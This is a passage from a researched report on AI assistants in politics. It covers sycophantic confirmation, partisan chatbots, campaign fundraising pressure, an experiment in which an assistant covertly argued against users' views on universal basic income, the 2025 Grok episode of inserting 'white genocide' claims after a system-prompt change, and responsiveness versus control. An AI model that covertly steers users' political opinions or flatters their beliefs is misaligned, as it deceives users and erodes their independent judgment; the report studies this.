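which is a probability of about 89%. But if the assistant searched for successes, it would have found three whether or not rent caps work in general. The examples then tell her almost nothing, and she should stay near 60%. Every fact was true, and her arithmetic was right.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* also tested the idea in a non-political task, in which people tried to work out the rule behind some numbers. An ordinary chatbot raised their confidence by 5.4 points on average, and the researchers could not distinguish its effects from those of a chatbot told to supply confirming examples. An operator's chatbot may therefore raise users' confidence in what they already believe without being told to confirm it.

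General assistants differ in how far they adapt to a user's politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested six of them with scripted users who differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. Claude refused most users. It engaged more with conservatives but did not adapt its answers to their views. Grok adapted its answers even on subjects the user had given no opinion on, such as gun control.

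### Assistants built for one side

When people can choose an assistant with a political leaning, many pick one that shares their own. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...*, offered 293 Americans a choice of two fact-checking chatbots, one drawing on left-leaning outlets and the other on right-leaning ones. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Participants saw lists of example outlets, so some may have chosen the bot whose outlets they recognized.

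A one-sided assistant can still correct its own side's mistakes. Both partisan bots labelled most headlines correctly, and people generally trusted false headlines less after a correct verdict, whichever bot gave it. But when a bot called a true headline false, trust in that headline also fell, by about one point on a five-point scale. He et al. did not test whether using a partisan bot makes people more extreme over time.

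*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) measures hostility between the parties by how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. In the experiment, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans talked with a chatbot that posed as a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. The gap in warmth was 3.1 points smaller after a same-party bot disagreed, and 5.3 points smaller after an opposing-party bot agreed, than after a same-party bot agreed.

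The experiment can't show whether the agreeing same-party bot made people more hostile, because it had no group without a political conversation. The agreeing bot may have changed nothing while the others reduced hostility. Nearly all the differences had disappeared when the researchers asked again at least four weeks later.

The study also complicates Rathje and colleagues' finding, because people's positions ended up about equally extreme whether the bot agreed or disagreed. This may be because participants had picked an issue that mattered to them and written out their position, and firm views are harder to change. On current evidence, agreeable assistants can make people more certain and extreme in the short run, but it isn't clear how often this happens or how long it lasts.

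### Talking with a bot for the other party

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,960 American partisans. The studies used chatbots that spoke as typical members of the other party, the reverse of a campaign assistant talking to its own supporters.

People were less reluctant to talk with these bots than with human opponents. In the first study, participants chose between a three-minute conversation about immigration and some time thinking about their own death. On average, they found the conversation as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death if the partner was human, and 5.1 minutes if it was an AI.

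In another study, the researchers randomly assigned Democrats to talk with a Republican bot for ten minutes, chat about cats and dogs, or play a video game. Those who talked with the Republican bot then rated Republicans 29 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17 in each of the other groups. The bot expressed more extreme views on the environment than real Republicans do, but Democrats had imagined Republicans to be even more extreme. As a result, Democrats' beliefs about Republicans became more accurate after such a conversation in a related study.

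Behaviour also changed slightly. After talking about immigration with an opposing-party bot, 67% of people chose a real conversation with someone from the other party over the exercise about death, compared with 61% after the chat about cats and dogs.

In a study of 1,104 Democrats, warmth toward the other side was 9.8 points higher than in the control group straight after a conversation with an AI, but only about 1 point higher a week later (95% interval −0.4 to 2.5). A campaign has little reason to offer such conversations, since they may make its supporters less zealous. But a few minutes with an AI changed participants' feelings about the other side considerably, if only briefly, and a campaign's assistant might make supporters feel colder toward the other side instead. Nobody appears to have tested that on real campaign supporters.

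### Organising and pressure

Campaigns have always urged supporters to act, and most of this is fair. If a supporter says she means to vote, a reminder on election morning helps her do it. But if she has refused to donate, asking again works against her decision.

Repeating a request doesn't make it unfair in itself, since people forget things and miss messages. In the automated-call experiment, three extra calls raised the effect from three additional votes per 1,000 people to seven. Further calls reduced the effect, so campaigns also have a practical reason to limit them.

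Even without AI, political fundraisers can ask the same person for money many times. The Los Angeles Times (2024) described Sandra, an 88-year-old in Orange County who had received 125 texts asking for donations by about noon one day. *Hook and squeeze*, an analysis of donation records, found a 91-year-old woman in a senior living facility who had given more than 25,000 times, for a total of over $250,000, or roughly $10 per gift. A single request for $10 would not look like pressure in a transcript, so a reviewer has to add up the requests and gifts for each person.

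A recurring donation can be fair, because it gives a campaign an income it can plan around, as experts told the reporters interviewed by KTVZ. Its fairness depends on whether the donor chose it. The Independent describes a large box on Kamala Harris's donation page that made it very clear that clicking it would make the gift recurring. Longreads' *How elderly dementia patients are unwittingly fueling political campaigns* (2024) reports that other campaigns have ticked such boxes in advance. It also describes Richard Benjamin, 81, who received fundraising messages and believed he was in personal contact with Donald Trump.

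Benjamin's case is a warning about assistants that write as the candidate. Mass texts gave him the impression that the candidate was writing to him, even though they never answered him. An assistant could reply within seconds, remember what he had said and ask for money again. A campaign can reduce the risk by having the assistant write as an AI, accept the first refusal, and stop asking once a donor reaches a monthly limit on requests or gifts. Above that limit, a staff member should contact the donor before the campaign takes more money.

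A campaign that ruled out appeals to regret would probably lose few signatures. In the second petition experiment, helping people plan when and how to act raised signing by 21.2 points. The most effective version, which could combine every technique, including getting people to imagine how they would regret doing nothing, raised it by 23.7 points.

### Extra signatures in the example campaign

Suppose the Reyes campaign asks all 1,000 people who reply to sign a petition to keep the local hospital open. If the effects found in the petition experiments held here, the conversations would produce 128 to 197 extra signatures, but there are good reasons to expect fewer.

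| Assumption | Extra signatures |
| --- | --- |
| Effect in the first experiment, 12.8 points | 128 |
| Effect in the second experiment, 19.7 points | 197 |
| First experiment's effect, halved because the campaign discloses its aim | 64 |
| Either effect, but only among the 100–200 people who exchange ten or more texts | 13–39 |

The AI in the experiments hid its purpose, but the Reyes campaign states it. Disclosing the aim halved attitude change in Britain, though nobody has tested whether it also halves the effect on signing. The last row uses an estimate from the vendor Vector Political that 10–20% of people who respond go on to exchange ten or more texts, roughly the length of the average conversation in the experiments. The true number could also be higher than any in the table if most of the 1,000 are supporters who have not yet signed, or lower if they would have signed anyway.

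Signatures are also a poor guide to votes. If the conversations raised turnout by as much as Resistbot's reminder did, they would add 18 voters. A plain text reminder would reach all 100,000 people, not just the 1% who reply, so it would add 250 voters if it worked as well as the texts in 2018. Some of those 250 would vote for Reyes's opponent, so the campaign would gain most by sending the reminder only to its supporters.

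The campaign can measure the effect on signing by randomly assigning 500 of the 1,000 to a conversation about the hospital and 500 to one about parks, then showing everyone the same petition. If 30% of the parks group sign, the estimated effect will be uncertain by about 6 points either way, which is precise enough to detect an effect like the one in the first experiment.

To see the effect on supporters, the campaign must identify them before the conversation, from its own records or an opening question. Labels the assistant attaches afterwards are unsuitable because the conversation may have changed what people say. The campaign should also ask both groups how certain they are of their choice and how warmly they feel towards people who back the opponent. With 250 supporters in each group, the uncertainty on a 0–100 warmth scale would be about 4 points either way. That is precise enough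 to detect a change as large as the one the opposing-party bots produced, but could miss a smaller rise in hostility.

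## Estimating the effect in ordinary use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to open a chat window, and the chatbot went straight to the subject under test. Outside a study, most people who get a campaign's text ignore it, and most people who open ChatGPT want help with something other than politics. To estimate what a system does to an electorate, a reviewer has to multiply four numbers:

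people moved = people reached × share who converse × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

For a campaign assistant, the first two numbers are the size of the contact list and the reply rate. For a general assistant, they are the number of users and the share of them to whom the assistant argues for a political position, regardless of who raised the subject.

Survey experiments measure the effect per conversation, and those with a follow-up survey also measure how much of it lasts. They don't measure how many people a campaign would reach or how many of those would converse, because the researchers recruit the participants and make sure they converse. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on political advertising, misinformation and AI propaganda, criticises most research in the field for this gap. The gap matters because a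 low number at any stage shrinks the total effect. If only one person in 1,000 has a conversation that moves them by 20 points, the overall effect is the same as that of a leaflet that moves everyone by 0.02 points.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from a field experiment that Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla published in November 2026 as *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own assistant, with web search, file uploads, voice and a phone app, so they could control its instructions while people used it much as they would use ChatGPT. Participants could import a summary of their preferences from an assistant they already used.

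The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Although they offered to pay, only 4,423 people enrolled, fewer than one in 1,000. After participants spent four weeks getting used to the assistant, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of those still active to three groups.

- For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their own earlier view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular cash payments to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
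- Another 1,106 people used the same assistant without the instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view of UBI. Everyone else chatted about autumn.

This lasted eight weeks, and participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations. About 81% of each group answered the final survey.

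| Shift towards the side the AI argued (95% interval) | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points on a yes-or-no question | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

The last row treats a survey question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as if it were a ballot measure, and counts neutral answers as votes against it.

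The evidence that the hidden argument had any effect is weak. The effect is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for movement in one direction. The researchers had registered that test in advance, but the 95% interval still reaches zero. None of the seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected an effect, and there was no sign of one building up. There is strong evidence, however, that the hidden argument had a much smaller effect than the open conversation.

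The tenfold gap somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect straight after it ended, whereas some people in the hidden-argument group had last heard about UBI weeks earlier. If about 40% of the open effect lasted a month, as in the British research on policy opinions, it would fall to about 0.14 standard deviations, still four times the hidden effect. Nobody can check this, because Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned second survey after finding such a small hidden effect.

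### Few openings and passing mentions

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the first group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home screen for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the first group had had at least one conversation that mentioned UBI. The assistant had raised it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

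It would have had even fewer chances on most political subjects. Velez and colleagues chose UBI partly because it relates to jobs and money. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, while immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

Rarity explains only part of the result, because people who did encounter the argument barely moved either. Being in the first group raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on the people who heard an argument because of the instruction:

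0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

The researchers' own estimate, from unrounded numbers, is 0.068 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.14), about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The calculation assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who never heard an argument.

This is probably because a passing mention is a weak argument. The sentences about UBI totaled a median of 54 words in a hidden-argument conversation and 212 in the open one. Hearing more passing mentions did not seem to change people's opinions more. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the assistant. The third with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

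The UBI instruction could also have had a small effect because it was badly written, but another test makes this unlikely. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For a random half, the assistant had a similar hidden instruction to take a favourable view of it. That half ended up 0.17 standard deviations more positive about social media than the others, and was still 0.10 more positive three weeks later. A slanted assistant can therefore shift the views of people who discuss the subject with it. A voter who asks about a ballot measure is in much the same position, so the small effect of the UBI instruction gives little reason to think a slanted assistant wouldn't sway her.

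### What users noticed

Nobody told participants when the assistant was arguing, but some seem to have sensed it. Compared with people who had the ordinary assistant, those whose assistant argued rated it 0.13 standard deviations higher for "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 higher for feeling biased. They were also less willing to recommend it or to keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations each. These differences are all between 0.12 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

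Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this would suffer commercially because users would drift away. Measured in standard deviations, the instruction lowered people's willingness to continue about three times as much as it lowered their opinions of UBI. But both effects were small, and the first group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. They were paid to use it, so their message counts are a poor guide to what unpaid users would do.

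### Limits in both directions

The experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Few Americans have firm views on UBI, and politicians from Bernie Sanders to Donald Trump have endorsed similar ideas, so party loyalty gave people little reason to resist. Participants were also paid, which kept them talking, and the researchers added the news stories and suggested topics to create openings for persuasion.

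Other features of the study probably made persuasion harder. The instruction was deliberately restrained and allowed at most one brief mention per conversation. The researchers did not train the model to be more persuasive or give it slanted sources to search. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks before the hidden arguments began, and people may trust a product more after years of use. They also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, and such warnings reduce persuasion.

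It is hard to say which set of limits matters more. The experiment is good evidence that a company cannot shift many people's views on a policy just by having its assistant slip in an occasional aside. It is much weaker evidence about an assistant that slants its answers when people ask about politics, because few participants asked about UBI themselves and nobody tested slanted answers about an election.

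### When Grok changed the subject

A less restrained company could have its assistant raise a subject in every conversation. Something close to this happened on May 14, 2025, with Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. For a few hours, Grok's account on the social network X kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white people there, especially farmers, are victims of an organised campaign of killing. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok answered and then added a monologue about attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Newsday (2025) reported that when the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?", Grok replied about the same subject.

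The claim is unfounded. Nolan and Smith (2025) report in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* that South African police data suggest farm attacks affect all racial groups and theft is the usual motive. Musk had often promoted the claim, and that week the Trump administration had brought a group of white South Africans to the United States as refugees.

xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that an employee had made to Grok's system prompt at 3:15 that morning. The company said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but did not say what the response was. When Fortune asked Grok itself, it replied that its creators had told it to accept the genocide claim as real. That answer made the headline but is poor evidence, since a model can invent an explanation of its own behaviour as easily as it can invent a statistic. Golbeck's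 reasoning is better. She pointed out that chatbot answers normally vary, while Grok's kept making nearly identical points, which suggested that somebody had written them into its instructions.

Some of the replies would have been unpersuasive as propaganda. In one, when asked how often the television service HBO had changed its name, Grok added that courts and experts attributed the attacks to general crime and that it was sceptical of both sides. No published study seems to have measured whether the episode changed anyone's mind.

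Grok's behaviour and the hidden UBI argument are close to opposite extremes. The UBI assistant was discreet, and 40% of its users never heard the argument. Grok raised its subject constantly, and within about a day X users had noticed, journalists had reported it and the replies had largely stopped. xAI deleted many of the replies, began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised to stop employees from changing them without review.

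The instruction given to Grok was easy to detect because Grok replied in public, where anyone could compare its answers. In a private app, the same instruction might have gone unnoticed for longer, especially if it applied only to questions about South Africa. Nobody has tested how much an operator could change a chatbot's answers between these extremes before users noticed.

### How often people bring up politics

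An assistant has its best chance to persuade when users raise politics themselves. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), by Claude's maker Anthropic, gives the most detailed figures, from an analysis of 250,000 US conversations in the last full week of September.

| Subject | Share of conversations | Number in the sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | about 14,400 |
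| Elections or voting | 0.51% | about 1,300 |
| Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | about 25 |

Velez and colleagues cite these numbers as a sign that political conversations are rare. Their own platform had a similar rate, with about 0.7% of conversations concerning the midterms.

On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). That was about ten times the September rate. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races, ballot measures and other low-profile contests.

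An average over a quiet week understates the opportunity to influence voters, because people ask chatbots the most questions close to the vote, when an effect has no time to fade. They also ask for advice most in contests where they probably have the weakest opinions. In the survey experiments, chatbots changed people's views much more on a little-known ballot measure than in the presidential race.

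These rates also depend heavily on definitions. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which used data Anthropic released for April and May 2026, found that politics made up about 0.5% of US conversations, about as much as home furnishing. Its category was much narrower than the one behind the 5.75% figure. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states that held primaries in May, the share of political conversations rose by about 20% relative to 22 states that voted later.

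The share of conversations that are about elections also differs from the share of people who have such conversations. If someone has 40 conversations with an assistant in a week and one is about the election, that is only 2.5% of her conversations, but she has still used the assistant for election information. This helps explain why 8% of American adults told Pew they used chatbots for election information even though elections accounted for so few of Claude's conversations.

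Claude's users may also differ from other people. Surveys in March and April 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group, and the polling company Ipsos found that 3% to 4% of US adults had used Claude in the past week. Users of more popular assistants might ask about politics more often or less often.

Still, 4% of American adults is over 10 million people. If a hidden instruction moved all of them by the 1 point estimated in the UBI experiment, it would change about 100,000 opinions. The 1 point estimate is probably too high for typical users, who aren't paid to have ten conversations a week, and the true effect could be zero. But a company with a large enough audience doesn't need a large effect on each person to change many opinions, whereas a campaign assistant with 1,000 conversations does.

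### What it costs to persuade someone

A campaign has to pay to reach people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) proposed judging chatbots by how much it costs to persuade each person, compared with ordinary campaigning. The framework builds on the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 argument that people have to receive a message before they can accept it. Kalla also worked on the UBI experiment, and he, Chen and Le later ran the comparison of seven newer models with campaign adverts.

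To study acceptance, the second step, the researchers ran two survey experiments with more than 10,000 Americans. In the first, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for lower college fees for immigrants in the country illegally by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points of that increase remained after five weeks. In the second, chatbots did no better overall than real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds.

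For the first step, the researchers went looking for people who would talk to a chatbot.

| How they recruited people | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adverts on Meta's platforms, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Adverts on Meta's platforms, $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site for paid research participants | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column divides the cost of a conversation by the 5 points that remained after five weeks. For example, $3.68 / 0.05 is about $74. These figures rest on very few conversations. The unpaid adverts cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations in which the user wrote anything.

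Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading someone with ordinary video adverts costs $100, which makes the chatbots look cheaper. But this result depends almost entirely on their assumption that chatbots would keep 100% of their effect in real life and adverts only 1%. The 1% figure was the lowest answer they received when they asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advert's effect in a survey experiment would survive in real life. The median answer was 14%.

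| Share of the survey effect that survives | Cost per person, video adverts | Cost per person, chatbot with unpaid Meta adverts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $1 | $74 |
| 14% | $7 | about $530 |
| 1% | $100 | about $7,400 |

If both methods lose the same share of their effect, the adverts are far cheaper. The researchers acknowledge that they treated the two differently, and say they did so to be conservative about the adverts. That makes sense for someone who wants to avoid underestimating a new risk, but a campaign manager would be wrong to treat the $48 to $74 as actual prices. A chatbot probably does keep more of its effect than an advert, since people choose to talk to it and can ignore an advert even when they can't skip it, but nobody has measured how much more.

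The $74 estimate may be too high for current chatbots, because the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025 and newer ones are more persuasive. In the later comparison, chatbots raised support for the same college policy by about 20 points instead of 13. If the same proportion of the effect lasted, the cost would fall to about $48. The estimate may also be too low for candidate elections. The researchers refer to a cost per vote, but they measured support for a policy, and votes for a candidate are harder to change, at least in a race between well-known people.

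Few people in the recruitment tests talked to the chatbot, either. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages, a rate similar to the reply rate to the Wisconsin texts. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the same advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations, which would persuade 57,000 people. Conversations with everyone on Prolific in the United States, about 110,000 people, would persuade 5,500.

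### From 100,000 texts to 30 votes

The Reyes campaign texts 100,000 people and gets 1,000 conversations. A vendor and a sceptic would argue about the remaining two numbers in the estimate.

| Effect per conversation | Share that lasts | People moved | Share of those texted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 points, as in the open UBI conversation | All of it | 210 | 0.21% |
| 3 points, assumed | All of it | 30 | 0.03% |
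| 3 points, assumed | 36–42% | 11–13 | about 0.01% |

The estimate of 210 is at the high end. It uses an effect measured for UBI, a policy few people had thought about, within minutes of the conversation and among volunteers who had agreed to take part. The Reyes campaign's 1,000 conversations include every reply, even "STOP", and many of the others will come from people who already support her and so can't be converted. The UBI figure also counts anyone who moved from neutral to mild support as a converted voter.

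The three-point estimate is a guess. In the American presidential experiment, the voting preferences of people who talked with rival bots differed by 2 to 3 points, so a single bot's effect was probably smaller. The effect could be larger for a State Senate candidate, who is much less familiar than Donald Trump, but the campaign's notice that the AI is there to win votes would reduce it.

The 36–42% figure applies a month after the conversation. If the Reyes campaign sends its texts in the final week, most of the 30 should still support her on polling day. If it sends them the previous winter and the effect fades as it did in the longest follow-up, about four will.

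These people also have to vote. If only half of them do, the 30 become 15. A rival campaign with its own assistant could cancel out some of those 15.

Thirty votes decide an election only if it is extremely close. If 30 people switch from the opponent to Reyes, they overturn a lead of up to 59 votes, because each switch changes the margin by two. The limit falls to 29 if those people would otherwise have left that contest blank. The method has no advantage in a small contest, because the contact list is smaller too. A town council candidate who texts 2,000 people can expect 20 conversations, which would yield less than one vote with a 3-point effect. In Wisconsin, the 10,000 replies would have meant about 300 votes, in a race that Chris Taylor won by a wide margin.

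The campaign may care more about the cost per vote than the total number of votes gained. If the texts and software cost $4,000, each vote costs $133 if the campaign gains 30 votes and more than $300 if it gains 11 to 13. At 210 votes, the estimate based on survey experiments, each would cost $19, so a vendor has good reason to quote those experiments.

The campaign can't measure the total effect directly. If it texted a random half of its list and compared the two halves, each with 50,000 people, the difference in support would be uncertain by about 0.6 percentage points either way, even if everyone answered a survey. The expected effect is 0.03 points, about 20 times smaller. The campaign has to measure the reply rate from its sending log and, separately, the effect on people who reply through a randomised comparison among them. To find out how much of the effect lasts, it can survey both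 groups in that comparison again just before polling day.

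## Telling responsiveness to citizens from control over them

Thirty votes will rarely decide an election, but the Reyes campaign's 1,000 conversations also give it a record of what voters said. The campaign can use that record to move its platform closer to what voters want, or to find wording that persuades them to support the platform it already has. Political actors are responsive when they adjust what they do to what citizens want, and they exercise control when they change what citizens want or do to suit themselves.

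Responsiveness to citizens and control over them both start with listening, so a vendor's promise to listen doesn't show which one a campaign is buying. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR, "We're listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before." As Panagopoulou points out, a campaign can use the same data to identify the electorate's needs or to manipulate voters. A reviewer therefore has to trace how the campaign uses the record of the conversations after they end.

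### Theories of responsiveness

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *Polyarchy* (1971), assumes that a key characteristic of a democracy is the government's "continuing responsiveness" to the preferences of its citizens, considered as political equals. He treats complete responsiveness as an ideal, like a perfect vacuum, against which people can measure real governments. In his view, all citizens need opportunities to form preferences, express them to one another and to the government, and have the government weigh those preferences equally.

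A campaign assistant mainly helps people express preferences, since a voter can tell it what she wants at any hour. It does less to help her form them. Dahl lists alternative sources of information among the things citizens need to form preferences, and an assistant that argues for one candidate is a single source. It may also make it harder to weigh citizens' preferences equally, because the Reyes campaign has detailed records from the 1,000 people who replied and nothing from the other 99,000.

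Hanna Pitkin, in *Political Representation*, defines representing people as acting in their interest while being responsive to their wishes. She thinks a representative should neither act as an independent expert nor merely carry out instructions. She expects a representative to be ready to respond when people object, not to react constantly. She also thinks that representation is compatible with leadership but not with manipulation, though she admits that the two are hard to distinguish.

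In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro argue that American politicians sometimes use opinion research to design policy, but more often use it to find the words and arguments most likely to win support for a policy they have already chosen. Jacobs and Shapiro call this strategy "crafted talk" and say its aim is to "simulate responsiveness". They quote consultants from both parties as saying that politicians "don't use a poll to reshape a program, but to reshape your argumentation".

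Crafted talk often fails. Jacobs and Shapiro describe how the Clinton White House tracked public opinion to help it present its health care plan, yet support for the plan fell by roughly 20 percentage points between September 1993 and the following summer. They think politicians overrate their power to move opinion, and find that crafted talk works better for opposing a policy than for promoting one. *Do politicians pander?*, a critique of the book, argues that the book's own case studies show public opinion constraining politicians more than Jacobs and Shapiro admit.

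Jane Mansbridge's *Rethinking Representation* (2003) helps explain why politicians try to change opinion. In the traditional "promissory" form of representation, politicians keep the promises they made at the last election. In "anticipatory" representation, they try to satisfy the preferences voters will have at the next election, which gives them a reason to change those preferences beforehand, whether by educating voters or by manipulating them. Mansbridge would judge politicians by the quality of their communication with voters between elections, as well as by whether policy matches voters' overall preferences.

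Lisa Disch's *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011) questions the idea that politicians can simply follow citizens' preferences. Researchers expect politicians to respond to what people want, yet they keep finding that what people want depends on context, including what politicians tell them. Disch thinks the fault lies with this expectation rather than with voters. Her later book, quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Is Representation Democratic?* (2022), objects that the usual view assumes citizens "form and fix their preferences" before they engage with politics. She argues that representatives help create the preferences they speak for. She judges a system by its "reflexivity", roughly how far it encourages people to object to how others represent them and takes up their objections.

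### The direction-of-change test

These theories suggest that we can test any political AI system by checking whether its conversations changed the politician's position or the citizen's.

| | Citizens' views stayed the same | Citizens' views moved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politician's position changed | Responsiveness | Influence in both directions |
| Politician's position stayed the same | No change in substance, though the wording may be new | Control |

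An honest campaign that argues well for a fixed platform belongs in the bottom right corner. This is fine in a single case, because campaigns exist to advocate, but the campaign shouldn't describe its advocacy as listening.

It is hard to show that a politician's position changed because of the conversations. A reviewer needs a dated record of the position before the conversations began, a dated change, and evidence connecting the change to what people said. Agreement between a politician and the public is not enough to show this connection. In *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 votes by US state legislators on 33 laws with referendum results in their districts. The legislators voted with the local majority 66% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, but their own ideology explained their votes better than local opinion did.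 Many of them probably agreed with their voters because the voters had elected someone who already shared their views.

Candidates can easily accept suggestions they already liked, so a change is better evidence of responsiveness when the campaign gave up something it wanted. A reviewer should ask for one case in which the record led to such a change.

A refusal doesn't prove control either, because a politician may listen carefully and still say no. Three other signs help in such cases.

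- **Reporting:** Somebody with power over policy sees the concerns, and the campaign publishes them. If only the advertising staff see them, they can change only the advertising.
- **Answers:** People can disagree and see a reply, including the reasons for a refusal.
- **Exit:** People can stop without getting more messages or losing something they need. A constituent with a housing emergency isn't free to leave if the chatbot is her only way to reach the office.

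### Anno's avatar and his manifesto

The best-documented attempt at responsiveness comes from Japan, where Takahiro Anno used an AI avatar in his 2024 campaign for governor of Tokyo. According to *Technical Notes on "AI Anno" in the Tokyo Gubernatorial Election*, the avatar had "learned" his manifesto and answered questions around the clock on YouTube and by phone. It answered 8,600 questions during a 17-day livestream, according to Schneier and Sanders (2026) in *Rewiring Democracy Now*. Anno finished fifth of 56 candidates, with more than 150,000 votes.

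The avatar mainly carried information from Anno to voters. Schneier and Sanders, who interviewed him, do not trace any policy change to the avatar. The changes they describe came through GitHub, a site for proposing and reviewing edits to software, where Anno posted his manifesto and invited the public to edit it.

When Schneier and Sanders asked Anno for a meaningful example, he named a GitHub user's July 2024 proposal for public funding to vaccinate pregnant women against RSV, a respiratory virus that can be dangerous to babies. Anno accepted it within a day, and the new text appeared in the manifesto. This clearly passes the test, because anyone can compare the wording before and after and see who suggested the change. Schneier and Sanders add that the funding later became national policy, but they offer no evidence that Anno's manifesto contributed to that.

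Anno accepted 87 changes in that campaign, some of which were technical updates. The RSV proposal fitted his existing public health platform, so it is better evidence that he was open to additions than that he would reverse a position.

### What Team Mirai changed

Anno founded a party, Team Mirai, in May 2025 and won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament, the Diet, that July. The party added a chatbot that turns a conversation into a proposed edit, so people no longer needed to know how to use GitHub. The party's first full manifesto drew about 9,700 suggestions, 98% of them through the chatbot. The party accepted 348 suggestions, including 190 from the chatbot. It therefore accepted about 2% of the chatbot suggestions and most of the others.

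| Route | Suggestions | Accepted | Share accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through the chatbot | about 9,500 | 190 | 2% |
| By other means | about 200 | 158 | about 80% |

The 80% is rough, because a small rounding error in the 98% would change it a lot, but the gap is too large for rounding to explain. People who edit the manifesto directly may write more usable proposals, or some of them may be party staff tidying the text. The chatbot may also file many vague or repeated suggestions. Even so, the chatbot brought in more accepted changes than Anno's whole 2024 manifesto. The 348 accepted changes, and what they changed, are better evidence of the public's influence than the 9,700 figure, which measures only how much people sent in.

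Another of the party's tools, the Action Board, makes the number of suggestions still harder to interpret. It gives supporters points and a place on a leaderboard for following the party's accounts, putting up posters or suggesting policies. Some may therefore suggest policies partly to earn points.

Team Mirai does well on reporting. By December 7, 2025, its AI interviewer had conducted more than 8,200 interviews on about 15 topics, and the party publishes each one anonymously. One consultation, on a bill to shrink the Diet, produced more than 36,000 messages. The software condensed them into 13 findings with dozens of citations to individual interviews, so readers can check the summary against what people wrote.

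In one 40-minute session on that bill, the interviewer asked whether the respondent would feel differently if the cuts fell on seats filled by proportional representation. The respondent pushed back against such details and insisted that the Diet had to show it could reform itself. The question was reasonable, but small parties like Team Mirai depend on proportional seats. There is no evidence that the party slanted the questions, but an auditor could check by comparing those put to supporters of the cuts with those put to opponents.

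Team Mirai won 11 lower house seats in the February 2026 election, with 3.97 million votes, or 6.9% of the total, according to Asia Times (2026). By early March, the party's chatbot had received nearly 39,000 questions and almost 6,200 suggestions, according to The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026).

The main issue was the national sales tax, which the major parties promised to cut. Schneier on Security's *Japan’s Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (2026) reports that the party reviewed dozens of suggestions and kept its position, which was to leave the tax unchanged, offer families a child tax credit and lower social insurance contributions. Anno explained that this meant less short-term relief from prices but steady funding for essential programmes.

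This case doesn't show that the feedback had any effect, because a party that ignored every message could have ended up with the same tax policy. Team Mirai did give a reason voters could dispute, which counts in its favor. A list of the suggestions it received on the tax, with its answer to each, would be better evidence. Schneier on Security says voters can see whether and how the party adopts their feedback, but doesn't report how many of the 2026 suggestions it accepted.

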